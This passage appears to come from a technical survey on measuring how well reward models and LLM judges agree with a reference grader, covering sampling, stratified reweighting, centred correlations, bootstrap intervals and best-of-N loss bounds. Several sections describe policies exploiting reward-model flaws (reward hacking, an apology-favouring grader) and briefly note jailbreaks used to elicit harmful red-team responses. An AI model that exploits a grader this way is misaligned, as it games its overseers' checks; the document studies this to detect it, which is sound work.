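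Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a top-scoring reward model to their own line of models, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

### Samples from the current policy

Outputs sampled from the current policy are the natural choice for a grader that will score that policy without changing it, whether to pick responses or to report a rate. They contain the mistakes the policy makes, in their real proportions.

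A strong policy may make too few mistakes to tell graders apart. Malik and colleagues first used stronger language models to generate the 16 responses, but so many responses were correct that the choice of reward model made little difference, so they went back to a weaker model. An evaluator with a strong policy can instead choose harder prompts to produce more mistakes.

There is a theoretical argument that samples from the current policy are enough for training too. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses which errors in a reward function affect a policy trained by policy gradient, the family of methods that includes PPO. In its simplified single-prompt model, an output influences training in proportion to its probability, so errors on sufficiently improbable outputs have a negligible effect.

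The longer training lasts, the more improbable the affected outputs have to be. If the errors are as large as possible and the final policy may differ by 1%, their formula allows these outputs a total starting probability of about 5 in 10 million for one unit of training time, and only 2 in 100 billion for two. This is a worst-case guarantee, and real training may tolerate more frequent errors, but no realistic sample could establish that errors are this rare. Mirage illustrates the danger, because the trained policies failed even though random movement rarely reached its spot.

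Shang and colleagues also tested the idea on real language models. They trained four small ones with 13 reward models each and checked which version of ranking accuracy best predicted the improvement, using another reward model as the reference. Giving more weight to probable responses did not help consistently. It usually helped not to count a wrong ranking as an error if all the worse responses scored below the policy's average for that prompt, because training pushes the policy away from such responses regardless. But no version had a correlation above 0.4 with the improvement, and some correlations were negative.

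A bad response that scores above the policy's average can slow training even if it never becomes the top choice. The most important errors for an evaluator to look for are therefore among all the responses with above-average scores, not just the top few.

### High scores and later checkpoints

An easy way to find a reward model's errors on high-scoring outputs is to generate many responses to each prompt and send the highest-scoring ones to the reference grader. If 1% of the policy's responses exploit a flaw in the reward model and get its highest scores, best-of-16 selection will pick one of them 15% of the time and best-of-100 selection 63% of the time, compared with 1% for a response chosen at random.

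Agreement is often worse among high-scoring responses. Bai and colleagues (2022), cited by McKinney and colleagues, found that a reward model predicted human preferences less accurately as the responses' scores rose. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) gives an extreme example. When asked for a company that gives back to the community, an over-trained model named none and repeated phrases about ensuring transparency, compliance and integrity. The learned reward model scored this response 7.1, while the reference scored it −0.9.

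Selecting from many samples finds only outputs that the current policy can already produce, but training can move the policy beyond them. An evaluator who plans to train on the grader should therefore also sample from later copies of the policy, or checkpoints, saved during training. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual pattern, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward rises for a while and then often falls. Scoring each checkpoint with both the grader and the reference can show when the true reward starts to fall, which a comparison on early outputs can't. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, treats the gap between the two scores as the measure of how far the policy has exploited the grader.

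Outputs from policy checkpoints can reveal flaws that nobody thought to test for. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A benchmark with few apologies would barely have shown this flaw, but training rewards a policy for exploiting it.

The disadvantage is that the evaluator has to do at least a short training run, which direct comparison was supposed to avoid. The outputs also depend on which grader the policy was trained against. If a team compares two reward models only on checkpoints trained with one of them, it will find that model's flaws and miss the other's. The fair procedure is to train a policy against each reward model and score both sets of outputs with both reward models and the reference grader.

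### Red-team outputs and mixtures of models

Red-team outputs are responses that testers get by deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. They are useful for safety graders because ordinary use produces few harmful responses. When Malik and colleagues built the safety part of RewardBench 2, recent language models refused nearly all the requests they should have refused. The researchers therefore added older and deliberately permissive models, and used simple jailbreaks to get the remaining bad responses.

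Such outputs can show whether a grader recognises harm, but not how often it is wrong in ordinary use, because that depends on how common harmful responses are. They may also be harmful in unusually obvious ways. The best reward models scored 90% or more on the safety part, while few scored above 60% on following precise instructions. The high safety scores don't mean that these reward models would do as well on the subtle failures of a current model.

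Mixing outputs from several models reveals errors that don't show up in one model's outputs. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked the responses of their own base model, or a close relative, somewhat higher than other reward models did, whatever preference data they were trained on. If all the responses come from one model, this bias raises every score by a similar amount, so correlation doesn't detect it. The bias matters when someone uses the reward model to compare a model from its own family with one from another family.

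The choice of outputs also matters when training a reward model. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) trained reward models on responses from the small policy itself, from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, or from both. The resulting policies won 26.8%, 22.4% and 30.7% of comparisons, respectively. The mixture's advantage disappeared on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, where it scored 0.303, compared with 0.304 for the policy's own responses. The language model that judged the comparisons had also labelled the training data, so training on the mixture may only have fitted the reward model to that judge's preferences.

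### Scoring every possible response

Researchers can avoid choosing outputs if the responses are short enough to score every possible one. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or word fragment, and each model's vocabulary contains about 128,000 or 256,000 of them.

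This revealed differences that few people would have thought to test for. Two reward models from the same developer gave their highest scores to "LOVE" and "freedom". One gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for violence, and the other mainly to fragments of code. Both also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups, perhaps because such words often appear in the rejected examples of safety training data.

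But a complete list of the vocabulary gives a fragment of code the same weight as "love", although almost no policy would answer with the fragment. A correlation over the whole list therefore mostly measures whether two reward models agree about outputs that policies almost never produce.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured which answers one language model favours more than another does. The largest differences in log probability came from tokens that neither model would ever produce, so they multiplied each difference by the average of the two probabilities. If a token has a probability of one in a billion under one model and one in a million under the other, this weighting reduces the difference from 6.9 to 0.000003. For a token with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, it reduces the difference from 0.69 to 0.21. When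 they trained a model to favour ten particular words, the weighted measure was the best at identifying those words.

Another solution is to use a list of meaningful answers. Christian, Kirk and colleagues also had the reward models rank about 7,500 people, things and concepts that visitors to a website had compared in pairs. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.55 between reward models and 0.29 between reward models and people. The correlation with people fell to 0.19 among the 100 items that people ranked highest and 0.08 among the 100 lowest. Most of the overall agreement is therefore about which things are good and which are bad, with much less about the order within either group.

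Scoring every possible answer becomes impractical at two tokens, since a vocabulary of 128,000 gives 16 billion pairs. For longer answers, the researchers used a search that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. One three-token result, "LIFE" with some punctuation, scored 9.4 on a reward model whose best single token scored 4.6. This kind of search is good for finding a grader's extreme scores but, as with red-team outputs, doesn't show how often they would occur.

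### Sampling in strata and reweighting

No single source of outputs is sufficient, so a practical approach is to combine several and record how much weight each should get. The evaluator first defines the population that the claim covers, such as all responses that the current model gave to users last week. The evaluator then divides this population into groups, or *strata*, using information available before anyone consults the reference, such as the topic, the language, the grader's score, or whether a second cheap grader disagrees. Each response must belong to exactly one stratum.

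The evaluator then draws a random sample from each stratum, oversampling high scores and disagreements, where errors are likely to be common or serious. To get the overall figure, the evaluator weights each stratum's result by its share of the population.

Suppose there are 10,000 responses and enough money for 300 expert labels. The grader passes or fails each response, and so does the expert.

| Stratum | Share of population | Labelled | Grader and expert agree | Weight of each response |
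|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second grader disagrees | 4% | 100 | 40 | 0.12 |
| High score, no disagreement | 6% | 100 | 70 | 0.18 |
| All others | 90% | 100 | 95 | 2.7 |

Each weight is the stratum's share of the population divided by its share of the sample, so for the largest stratum it is 0.90 / 0.333 = 2.7. The overall agreement is 0.04 × 40% + 0.06 × 70% + 0.90 × 95% = 91.3%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 205 out of 300, or 68.3%, which is far too low because the sample has a disproportionate number of difficult cases by design.

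Oversampling makes the overall figure slightly less precise, with a margin of error of about 3.9 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for a simple random sample of 300. But a simple random sample would contain only about 18 responses from the high-score stratum, and the margin for that stratum would be 21 points instead of 9. Oversampling is usually the better choice because a team planning to train on the grader most needs to know the 70% figure for that stratum.

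The team can also use the same labels to estimate agreement on a different population. If the team uses the grader to pick the best of 16 responses, high scores will be much more common among the responses that users see. With shares of 10%, 70% and 20%, in the order of the table, estimated agreement falls to 72%. This estimate assumes that the selected responses resemble the others in their stratum. If selection favours the very highest scores, the team should split the high-score stratum further or label some of the selected responses directly.

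Reweighting can't make up for outputs that the sample leaves out. No reweighting would have revealed Mirage's flaw if every step had come from the expert. Outputs from red-teaming and later checkpoints are in the sample but have no known share of ordinary use, so they should have their own rows in the results and stay out of the overall figure.

The evaluator should report the agreement and the number of labels for each stratum next to the overall figure, so that readers with a different use in mind can weight the strata by their own shares. For a Pearson distance, readers also need the means, variances and covariance of the scores in each stratum, because the overall correlation is not an average of the correlations in the strata. In the example of the eight responses, the correlation is 0 among the poor responses and 0 among the good ones, but 0.98 overall.

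## Computing agreement for complete text responses

EPIC, DARD and STARC compare rewards for single steps, but most graders of text give one score to a complete response, which makes agreement much simpler to compute. Shaping can only shift such scores by the same amount for every response to a prompt. An evaluator can remove this shift by subtracting the prompt's average score, without a transition model or any training.

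### What shaping does to a response's score

When the whole response y counts as a single action taken from the prompt x, shaping adds γΦ(end) − Φ(x) to its score. With Φ = 0 at the end of the text, as the condition on final states requires, this leaves:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − Φ(x)

Shaping subtracts the same amount, Φ(x), from the score of every response to prompt x. Φ(x) can be any number and can differ between prompts, so two graders are equivalent up to shaping exactly when the difference between their scores depends only on the prompt.

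Some graders score each token instead. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) uses no discount in this case, so shaping adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) at each token, where s and s′ are the text before and after it. When these terms are summed over the response, the intermediate potentials cancel, which again leaves −Φ(x), however long the response is.

Here is an example with three tokens, where the original grader gives its whole score at the last token, as reward models usually do.

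| Token | Potential before → after | Shaping | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 → 1 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Second | 1 → 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Third | 5 → 0 | −5 | 4 | −1 |
| Total | | −3 | 4 | 1 |

The total reward has fallen by 3, the potential of the prompt, and would fall by the same amount for any other response to this prompt. The two graders therefore rank responses to this prompt identically, even though their token-level rewards have a correlation of −0.36, which looks like mild disagreement. Someone who wants to know whether two graders favour the same responses should compare total rewards rather than token-level ones.

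### The same equivalence from preference training

The per-prompt shift also arises in work on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) defines two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt. It gives lemmas showing that equivalent reward functions predict the same preferences under the Bradley–Terry model and have the same optimal policy when training includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

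The lemma about training follows from the formula for the optimal policy. If π₀ is the starting model and λ the weight of the penalty, then:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/λ), so this factor cancels. Suppose three responses are equally likely before training, their rewards are 1, 2 and 3, and λ = 1. Their probabilities after training are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Rewards of 11, 12 and 13 give the same probabilities.

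The converse also holds. Solving the formula for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = λ log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + λ log Z(x)

If two reward functions lead to the same policy with the same λ, they have the same first term and can differ only in the second term, which depends only on the prompt. Per-prompt shifts are therefore the only changes to the reward that don't affect the policy this kind of training produces.

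Any model trained with DPO can also serve as a grader, because the first term of the formula gives every response a score. Training leaves λ log Z(x) unknown, so the scores have an unknown offset that differs between prompts. Comparing them with a reference makes sense only after removing this offset.

*From r to Q* extends this to single tokens. For one token, λ log(π/π₀) equals the token's reward plus a potential-shaping term. The potential is the best achievable value of the text so far, and it is 0 at the end. In one example, a model trained only on preferences between whole summaries was given a summary with a wrong salary and a wrong job title, and its token scores picked out those two errors. A reward model that puts its whole score on the last token can't locate errors this way, even if its totals are equivalent.

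### Subtracting the prompt's mean score

Value-adjusted levelling, the practical way to canonicalise a reward for STARC, subtracts the expected return from the current state under a fixed policy π and adds the expected return from the next state. When the whole response is one action, the next state is always the end of the text, where the expected return is 0. The expected return from the prompt is just the average score of π's responses. The canonical score is therefore:

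c(x, y) = r(x, y) − average score of π's responses to x

Working token by token gives the same result, because the intermediate values cancel when summed over the tokens, leaving the response's total minus the expected total for the prompt.

The evaluator samples several responses to each prompt and has both the grader and the reference score all of them. The evaluator then computes each prompt's mean score separately for the grader and the reference, and subtracts it from the corresponding scores. Two responses per prompt are enough to remove the shift exactly. With only one response per prompt, every centred score is 0, so the data set contains no information about agreement within prompts, however many labels it has.

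Centring leaves one difference to ignore, a positive scale factor common to all prompts, and a correlation takes care of that. If a and b are the centred scores from the grader and the reference, the *centred correlation* is:

ρ = Σab / √(Σa² × Σb²)

The sums run over all responses to all prompts. We then compute the Pearson distance as before, and it is the natural version of the STARC distance for text. It differs from the ordinary, or *pooled*, correlation only in that it subtracts each prompt's mean instead of one overall mean.

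### Why the pooled correlation misleads

The difference can reach its maximum possible value. Each of these two examples has two prompts, separated by a semicolon, with three responses per prompt.

| Reference scores | Grader scores | Pooled correlation | Centred correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3; 1, 2, 3 | 11, 12, 13; 1, 2, 3 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 11, 12, 13; 1, 2, 3 | 13, 12, 11; 3, 2, 1 | 0.95 | −1 |

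In the top row, the grader matches the reference except that it adds 10 to every response to one prompt. Measured from the overall means, the squared scores sum to 4 for the reference and 154 for the grader, and the products of the paired scores sum to 4. The pooled correlation is therefore 4/√(4 × 154) = 0.16, and the distance is 0.65. After centring within each prompt, both lists are −1, 0, 1, −1, 0, 1, and the distance is 0.

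In the bottom row, the grader reverses the order of the responses to both prompts. The pooled correlation is still 146/154 = 0.95, because the large difference between the prompts contributes 150 to the sum of products and the differences within them contribute only −4. The pooled distance is 0.16, which looks good, but the centred distance is 1. Anyone who used this grader to pick the best of three responses would always get the worst one.

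In general, the pooled correlation is a weighted sum of two correlations:

pooled = √(B₁B₂) × correlation of prompt means + √(W₁W₂) × centred correlation

B₁ and B₂ are the shares of the grader's and the reference's variance that lie between prompts, and W₁ and W₂ are the remaining shares, which lie within prompts.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a milder version of the bottom row in real data. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Its scores had a pooled correlation of 0.47 with the reference, but a centred correlation of only 0.27. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference. By the formula, agreement within prompts therefore contributed only about 0.06 of the 0.47. Choosing the response that GPT-5 scored highest achieved 21% of the improvement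 that a perfect choice would have made over a random one.

The pooled figure can also understate agreement. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (*Poolwise*, 2026) studied six reward models on HelpSteer2, a set of responses with human ratings. Differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the reward models' scores, but almost none of the variance in the human ratings. At 64%, a reward model that agreed perfectly with people on the responses to each prompt would have a pooled correlation of only √0.36, or 0.6.

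### Matching the measure to the use

Whether to centre the scores depends on how the grader is used. The table shows, for each use, which changes to the scores have no effect.

| Use | Per-prompt shift | Per-prompt scale | Any increasing per-prompt transformation | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL-regularised training | Ignored | Matters | Matters | Centred correlation, with a check on scale |
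| Group-normalised training | Ignored | Ignored | Matters | Average of the correlations within each prompt |
| Best-of-N selection | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored | Pairwise accuracy, or the score lost by the selection |
| One pass mark for all prompts | Matters | Matters | Matters | Agreement on passes and fails at that mark |

*KL-regularised training* penalises drift, usually with a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. In the earlier example with scores of 1, 2 and 3, multiplying the scores by 10 weakens the penalty relative to the reward and raises the probability of the best response from 0.67 to more than 0.9999. If a grader scales up its scores like this for some prompts and not others, the policy will change drastically on some topics and hardly at all on others.

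The centred correlation detects a scale that varies between prompts, but not one that is wrong by the same factor for all prompts. This doesn't matter if the developer will adjust λ to suit the grader. If λ is fixed, the average squared difference between the two sets of centred scores is a better measure. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent error. It有 takes the difference between the grader's scores for two random responses to a prompt, subtracts the same difference for the reference, and averages the square of the result. This average is exactly twice the average squared difference between the centred scores. For their own variant of DPO, Viano, Zhou and colleagues prove that the loss from inaccurate ratings grows at most with the square root of this error. Their bound also contains a factor for how much more likely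 a policy can make a response than it was in the training data, which plays a similar role to K in EPIC's regret bound.

Shifting the rewards doesn't change the policy that training would ideally reach, but large shifts can make the signal noisier during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues mention that earlier projects rescaled rewards to an average of 0 for each prompt for this reason.

*Group-normalised training* includes methods such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which sample a group of responses to each prompt and train on:

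(score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns scores of 1, 2 and 3 and scores of 10, 20 and 30 into the same values, −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Relative spacing still matters, since scores of 1, 2 and 30 would give the first two responses nearly the same value. Some versions only subtract the mean, which removes differences in offset but not in scale.

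Bringing scores closer to the reference may not improve best-of-N selection. Landesberg recalibrated the scores of five judges with increasing functions, which raised the pooled correlation by about 23% on average but hardly changed the quality of the selected responses. Someone looking only at the pooled correlation would have wrongly concluded that selection had improved.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, also argue that selecting from samples only requires ordering them correctly. But they require the same increasing function for all prompts, so the grader must also correctly order responses to different prompts. Best-of-N doesn't need this, but it is necessary when keeping the highest-scoring 30% of a large pool of responses, for example to build a training set.

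Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show that centring works badly for that task. They used the six reward models to select the best 30% of responses to 378 prompts. People had rated the responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The responses selected by raw score had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, while a random selection would have averaged 2.83. They then centred the scores by subtracting each prompt's average score, which they estimated from separately generated responses. This kept the order within each prompt but lowered the average rating of the selected responses by between 0.07 and 0.33, because some prompts had better responses than others and centring removed that information.

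They also trained two versions of a small reward model, one with each prompt's average rating included in the training and one without. The version without the averages ordered responses to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% compared with 75.3%), but the responses it selected from the pool had an average rating 0.12 lower. Comparing the two only within prompts would therefore have led to choosing the wrong one for this use.

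A fixed pass mark is the most demanding use of reward model scores, because even transforming the scores the same way for every prompt changes which responses pass unless someone adjusts the mark to match. For five of the six reward models, a mark that kept 30% of the responses in one half of the data kept 46% to 60% of those in HelpSteer2. A safety team that sets a pass mark on one set of prompts should therefore recheck it on every new set.

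### Three measures on one small data set

Centred correlation, pairwise accuracy and rank correlation are all unaffected by per-prompt shifts, but they can rank graders differently. Suppose the reference gives 0, 1, 2 and 9 to four responses to one prompt, and 4, 5, 6 and 7 to four responses to another. The table compares four graders on these responses. Pairwise accuracy is the share of same-prompt pairs that the grader orders correctly. Rank correlation is Kendall's tau, averaged over the two prompts. The last column shows how far the reference score of the grader's top choice falls below the highest reference score for that prompt, on average.

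| Grader's scores | Centred correlation | Average correlation within prompts | Pairwise accuracy | Rank correlation | Loss in best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two worst swapped: 1, 0, 2, 9; 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 92% | 0.83 | 0 |
| Two best swapped: 0, 1, 9, 2; 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 92% | 0.83 | 3.5 |
| Second prompt reversed: 0, 1, 2, 9; 7, 6, 5, 4 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 50% | 0.00 | 1.5 |
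| Right order, even steps: 1, 2, 3, 4; 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

Pairwise accuracy can't distinguish the top two graders, since each gets one pair in 12 wrong. But one ranks two poor responses in the wrong order, while the other prefers a response worth 2 to one worth 9. The centred correlation reflects this difference because it gives more weight to large gaps.

The same weighting is a weakness when comparing the bottom two graders. Their centred correlations are almost equal, although one orders every pair correctly and the other gets half of them wrong. The squared centred reference scores add up to 50 for the first prompt and 5 for the second, so the second prompt has little effect on the result. This is reasonable if the 9 represents a real difference in quality, but not if the raters happened to use more of the scale for the first prompt. Averaging the within-prompt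 correlations gives each prompt equal weight, so the reversed ordering on the second prompt clearly lowers the average.

Without ties, and with the same number of responses to each prompt, the rank correlation is always twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, so it adds no information. With ties, the evaluator has to decide how to count them. In Landesberg's data, GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and tied 67% of the pairs. It was right on 67.6% of the pairs without ties, but if each tie counts as half right, its accuracy drops to 55.2%. The lower figure better reflects best-of-N performance, since the system has to choose at random between tied responses. Much of the problem came from asking for scores. When GPT-5 compared two responses directly, ties fell from 60% of pairs to 4%, and its share of the possible improvement from choosing between two responses rose from 21% to 61%.

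No measure of agreement fully replaces the last column. Landesberg also tested five judges on 500 prompts, and those with a higher centred correlation generally selected better responses. Llama 3.3 70B had a centred correlation of 0.23 and achieved 19% of the possible improvement, while GPT-5.2 had 0.70 and achieved 69%. But Claude Sonnet 4 achieved 48% with a correlation of 0.42, while GPT-4.1-mini achieved 44% with 0.47. If the grader will only be used for best-of-N selection, it makes sense to calculate the loss directly from the same labels.

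### An interval from resampling prompts

Each of these figures needs a confidence interval. The usual formulas make the interval too narrow because they treat every response or pair as independent, but responses to the same prompt are not. A grader that misunderstands a prompt is likely to misjudge most of the responses to it, and the centred scores for one prompt are dependent because they must add up to 0.

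Suppose an evaluator has five responses to each of 50 prompts, which gives ten pairs per prompt. The grader orders every pair correctly for 35 prompts and every pair wrongly for the other 15, so its accuracy is 70%. Treating the 500 pairs as independent gives a margin of error of 4 percentage points. But all ten pairs from a prompt have the same result, so the data contain only 50 independent results and the correct margin is about 13 points. Real graders' results vary more within a prompt, so the correct margin usually lies between these two values.

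Resampling whole prompts, a form of the bootstrap, gives a suitable interval without any assumption about how closely the responses are related:

1. From the N prompts in the data, draw N at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Take all the responses to each drawn prompt, with their scores from the grader and the reference.
3. Recompute the whole result, including any centring or selection.
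4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

With this method, Landesberg's interval for the centred correlation of 0.27 runs from 0.23 to 0.30. The textbook formula for 20,000 independent responses would give a margin of about ±0.013, less than half as wide. Part of the gap may come from the scores not following the normal distribution the formula assumes, which is another reason to prefer resampling.

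To compare two graders, the evaluator should use the same prompts for both in each resample and compute the difference between their results. Prompts that are hard for one grader are often hard for the other, and taking the difference cancels this shared difficulty. Separate intervals for the two graders can overlap even when the difference is clear. If the claim is about a training method rather than one finished reward model, the training runs need resampling too. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained each version of their reward model five times and resampled both prompts and training runs. They found a difference of 0.12 in average rating, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.16, widened to account for making two comparisons.

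The unit to resample is the largest group of responses that belong together. If several prompts come from one conversation, or are rewordings of one question, the evaluator should draw them together. If the prompts came from strata, the evaluator should draw the same number from each stratum as in the original sample and keep the weights. For a given number of labels, using more prompts with fewer responses each usually gives a narrower interval. With only a handful of prompts, as in the small data set above, the method can't produce a meaningful interval.

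## Checking the assumptions that free-form text breaks

Anyone with two columns of scores can compute a centred correlation, but the theory behind it comes from small environments with fixed reward functions. Free-form text breaks several of the theory's assumptions, and some of these failures can't be detected from the correlation itself.

### Steps between unrelated texts

Rafailov and colleagues define a text state as all the text so far, so each state can be reached by only one route, whereas a robot in a grid can reach the same square by many. No single token turns half a recipe into half a legal letter, and two texts that differ in one word stay different however they continue. But EPIC's formula draws S and S′ independently, so it requires rewards for steps between states that no token connects.

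If a grader takes only finished text as input, the reward for any step has to be the score of the text at the end of it, g(s′). EPIC's canonical form is then:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = g(s′) + γE[g(S′)] − E[g(S′)] − γE[g(S′)] = g(s′) − E[g(S′)]

*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the same derivation for graders of images. For these graders, as for any reward that depends only on the state entered, the EPIC distance is the pooled Pearson distance, which does not remove per-prompt shifts. In the earlier example, where a grader matches the reference but adds 10 to the score of every response to one prompt, the EPIC distance is 0.65.

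This is consistent with the proof that EPIC is unaffected by shaping. Shaping subtracts the potential of the state being left, while the grader takes the prompt from the state being entered. On real steps, both states contain the same prompt, so a per-prompt shift is equivalent to shaping. On EPIC's mixed steps, the prompts differ, so the averages no longer cancel the shift.

Leaving out the mixed steps doesn't help either. Text records normally have no mixed steps. Nyanhongo and colleagues treat such records as EPIC's worst case, because two of the four terms in the formula drop out, leaving only the reward minus a constant.

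An evaluator could imitate the mixed steps by pairing each prompt with responses to other prompts. That would remove the shift, but the correction for a legal question would then depend on how the grader scores unrelated responses to it, such as a recipe. Wulfe and colleagues found learned rewards unreliable on this kind of input. Their formula, DARD, does better because it averages only over states that can follow. There is no reward after the end of a text, so for complete responses DARD reduces to the score minus the prompt's mean, which is the centred score. But when applied token by token, DARD still requires a reward for an impossible step, from the text plus one next word to a continuation of the same text plus a different next word.

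### Scores for unfinished responses

Comparing graders token by token, or steering a response while a model is still writing it, requires scores for unfinished text. Most reward models have learned only from complete responses. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that this training does not constrain the scores of partial responses. A reward model could give 0 to every unfinished text and the full score at the last token, and still fit the preference data perfectly. Steering with it would have no effect before the last token.

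Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested ordinary reward models built on seven language models. They picked the better of two complete responses 84–94% of the time, but only 48–60% of the time when given just the first half of each response, which is close to guessing. The halves did contain useful information, because the largest model reached 88.9% on them after Nikulkov added two training terms that pull each token's score towards the final score and towards the next token's score. The two smallest models reached only 58% and 64%.

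Some other measurements look much better. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between the score of a response's first 100 tokens and its final score. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025), the correlation rose from 0.51 after the first block of text to 0.97 after the third. But the 0.81 was calculated across responses to many prompts, so part of it probably reflects differences between prompts, which affect both the partial and final scores. It also includes responses shorter than 100 tokens, for which the two scores are identical. Choosing between two half-finished answers to the same prompt is a harder test and closer to how people use partial scores. *TreeBoN* (2024) scored responses sentence by sentence and describes the partial scores as "chaotic and not accurate".

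The simplest solution is to compare graders only on complete responses. If a grader has to score partial ones, the evaluator can cut some responses short, have the policy finish each one several times, and check whether the grader's score for the partial response predicts the reference's average score for the finished versions. The result applies only to that policy, since models may differ in how well they recover from a weak opening.

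Developers can also train the reward model on partial responses. Rashid and colleagues label the beginning of every chosen response as better than an equally long beginning of the rejected one. They prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the scores then give the probability that one beginning leads to a better response than another.

### How much a sample can cover

Any sample covers only a tiny fraction of possible responses, so the coverage ratio K in the regret bound of Gleave and colleagues can be very large. If a kind of output has a probability of one in a million in the distribution being sampled and one half after training, K is at least 500,000. A sample of 10,000 responses would have about a 1% chance of containing such an output.

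A penalty for drifting from the starting model limits K, but often not by much. The formula for the optimal policy implies that if rewards range from 0 to 10 and λ = 1, training can make a response up to e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely.

Even ordinary progress in language models can take responses outside the range a grader was trained on. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to difficult maths problems. They combined three judge models with three training methods, and trained each judge on answers from older, weaker language models. All nine judges were less accurate on answers from newer, stronger models, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Part of this drop could be because the stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. Better evidence that the training answers matter is that training on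 the stronger models' answers instead improved accuracy on those answers in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

Best-of-N selection is much easier to cover. A response can win only if it is among the N samples, and the chance of that is at most N times its original probability, so K is at most N. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of selecting a response y when there are no ties:

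F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

Here F(y) is the probability that a random response scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores lower. If each response is very improbable, selection multiplies the probability of y by about N × F(y)^(N−1), as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives. With N = 16, the factor is 16 for the very best responses, 3.3 for one at the 90th percentile and 0.0005 for one at the 50th.

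This makes it possible to turn a distance into a limit on what best-of-N can lose. Scale the centred scores of the grader, a, and the reference, b, so that both have a standard deviation of 1 over the policy's own responses. The argument then has three steps:

1. With correlation ρ and Pearson distance D, the average of (a − b)² is 2(1 − ρ), which equals 4D².
2. Selection multiplies the probability of any response by at most K, so the average of (a − b)² over the selected responses is at most 4KD². The average gap between a and b is therefore at most 2√K·D.
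3. As in EPIC's bound, the grader can be wrong about both choices, so the loss is at most twice this gap, or 4√K·D standard deviations of the reference score.

The table applies this to a distance of 0.1, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.98. The gain is the average improvement over a random response from choosing responses by their reference scores, assuming those scores follow a normal distribution.

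| N | Gain from perfect selection | Limit on the loss | Loss if both scores are jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.04 |
| 64 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 0.05 |

For N = 16, even a correlation of 0.98 guarantees almost none of the possible gain of 1.8, because the grader could still lose 1.6 of it. The typical loss is far smaller. When scores are jointly normal, a grader with correlation ρ achieves a fraction ρ of the possible gain, which roughly matches the results of Landesberg's five judges.

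The difference between the limit and the typical loss depends on where the errors are. Suppose a grader is perfect except that it overrates 0.4% of responses, all of average quality, by 3.2 standard deviations. Its correlation with the reference is still 0.98. With N = 16, one of these responses turns up for 6% of prompts and nearly always wins, for an average loss of about 0.11. With N = 256, one turns up for 64% of prompts, and the grader loses about half of the possible gain. Anyone who plans to increase N should have the reference score the winners at the larger N, because the problem won't show up in the old correlation.

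### Graders that change their verdicts

Everything so far assumes that a grader gives the same output the same score each time. A trained reward model normally does, but a prompted language model may not. *Rating Roulette* (2025) tested models on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, and the most consistent one gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases.

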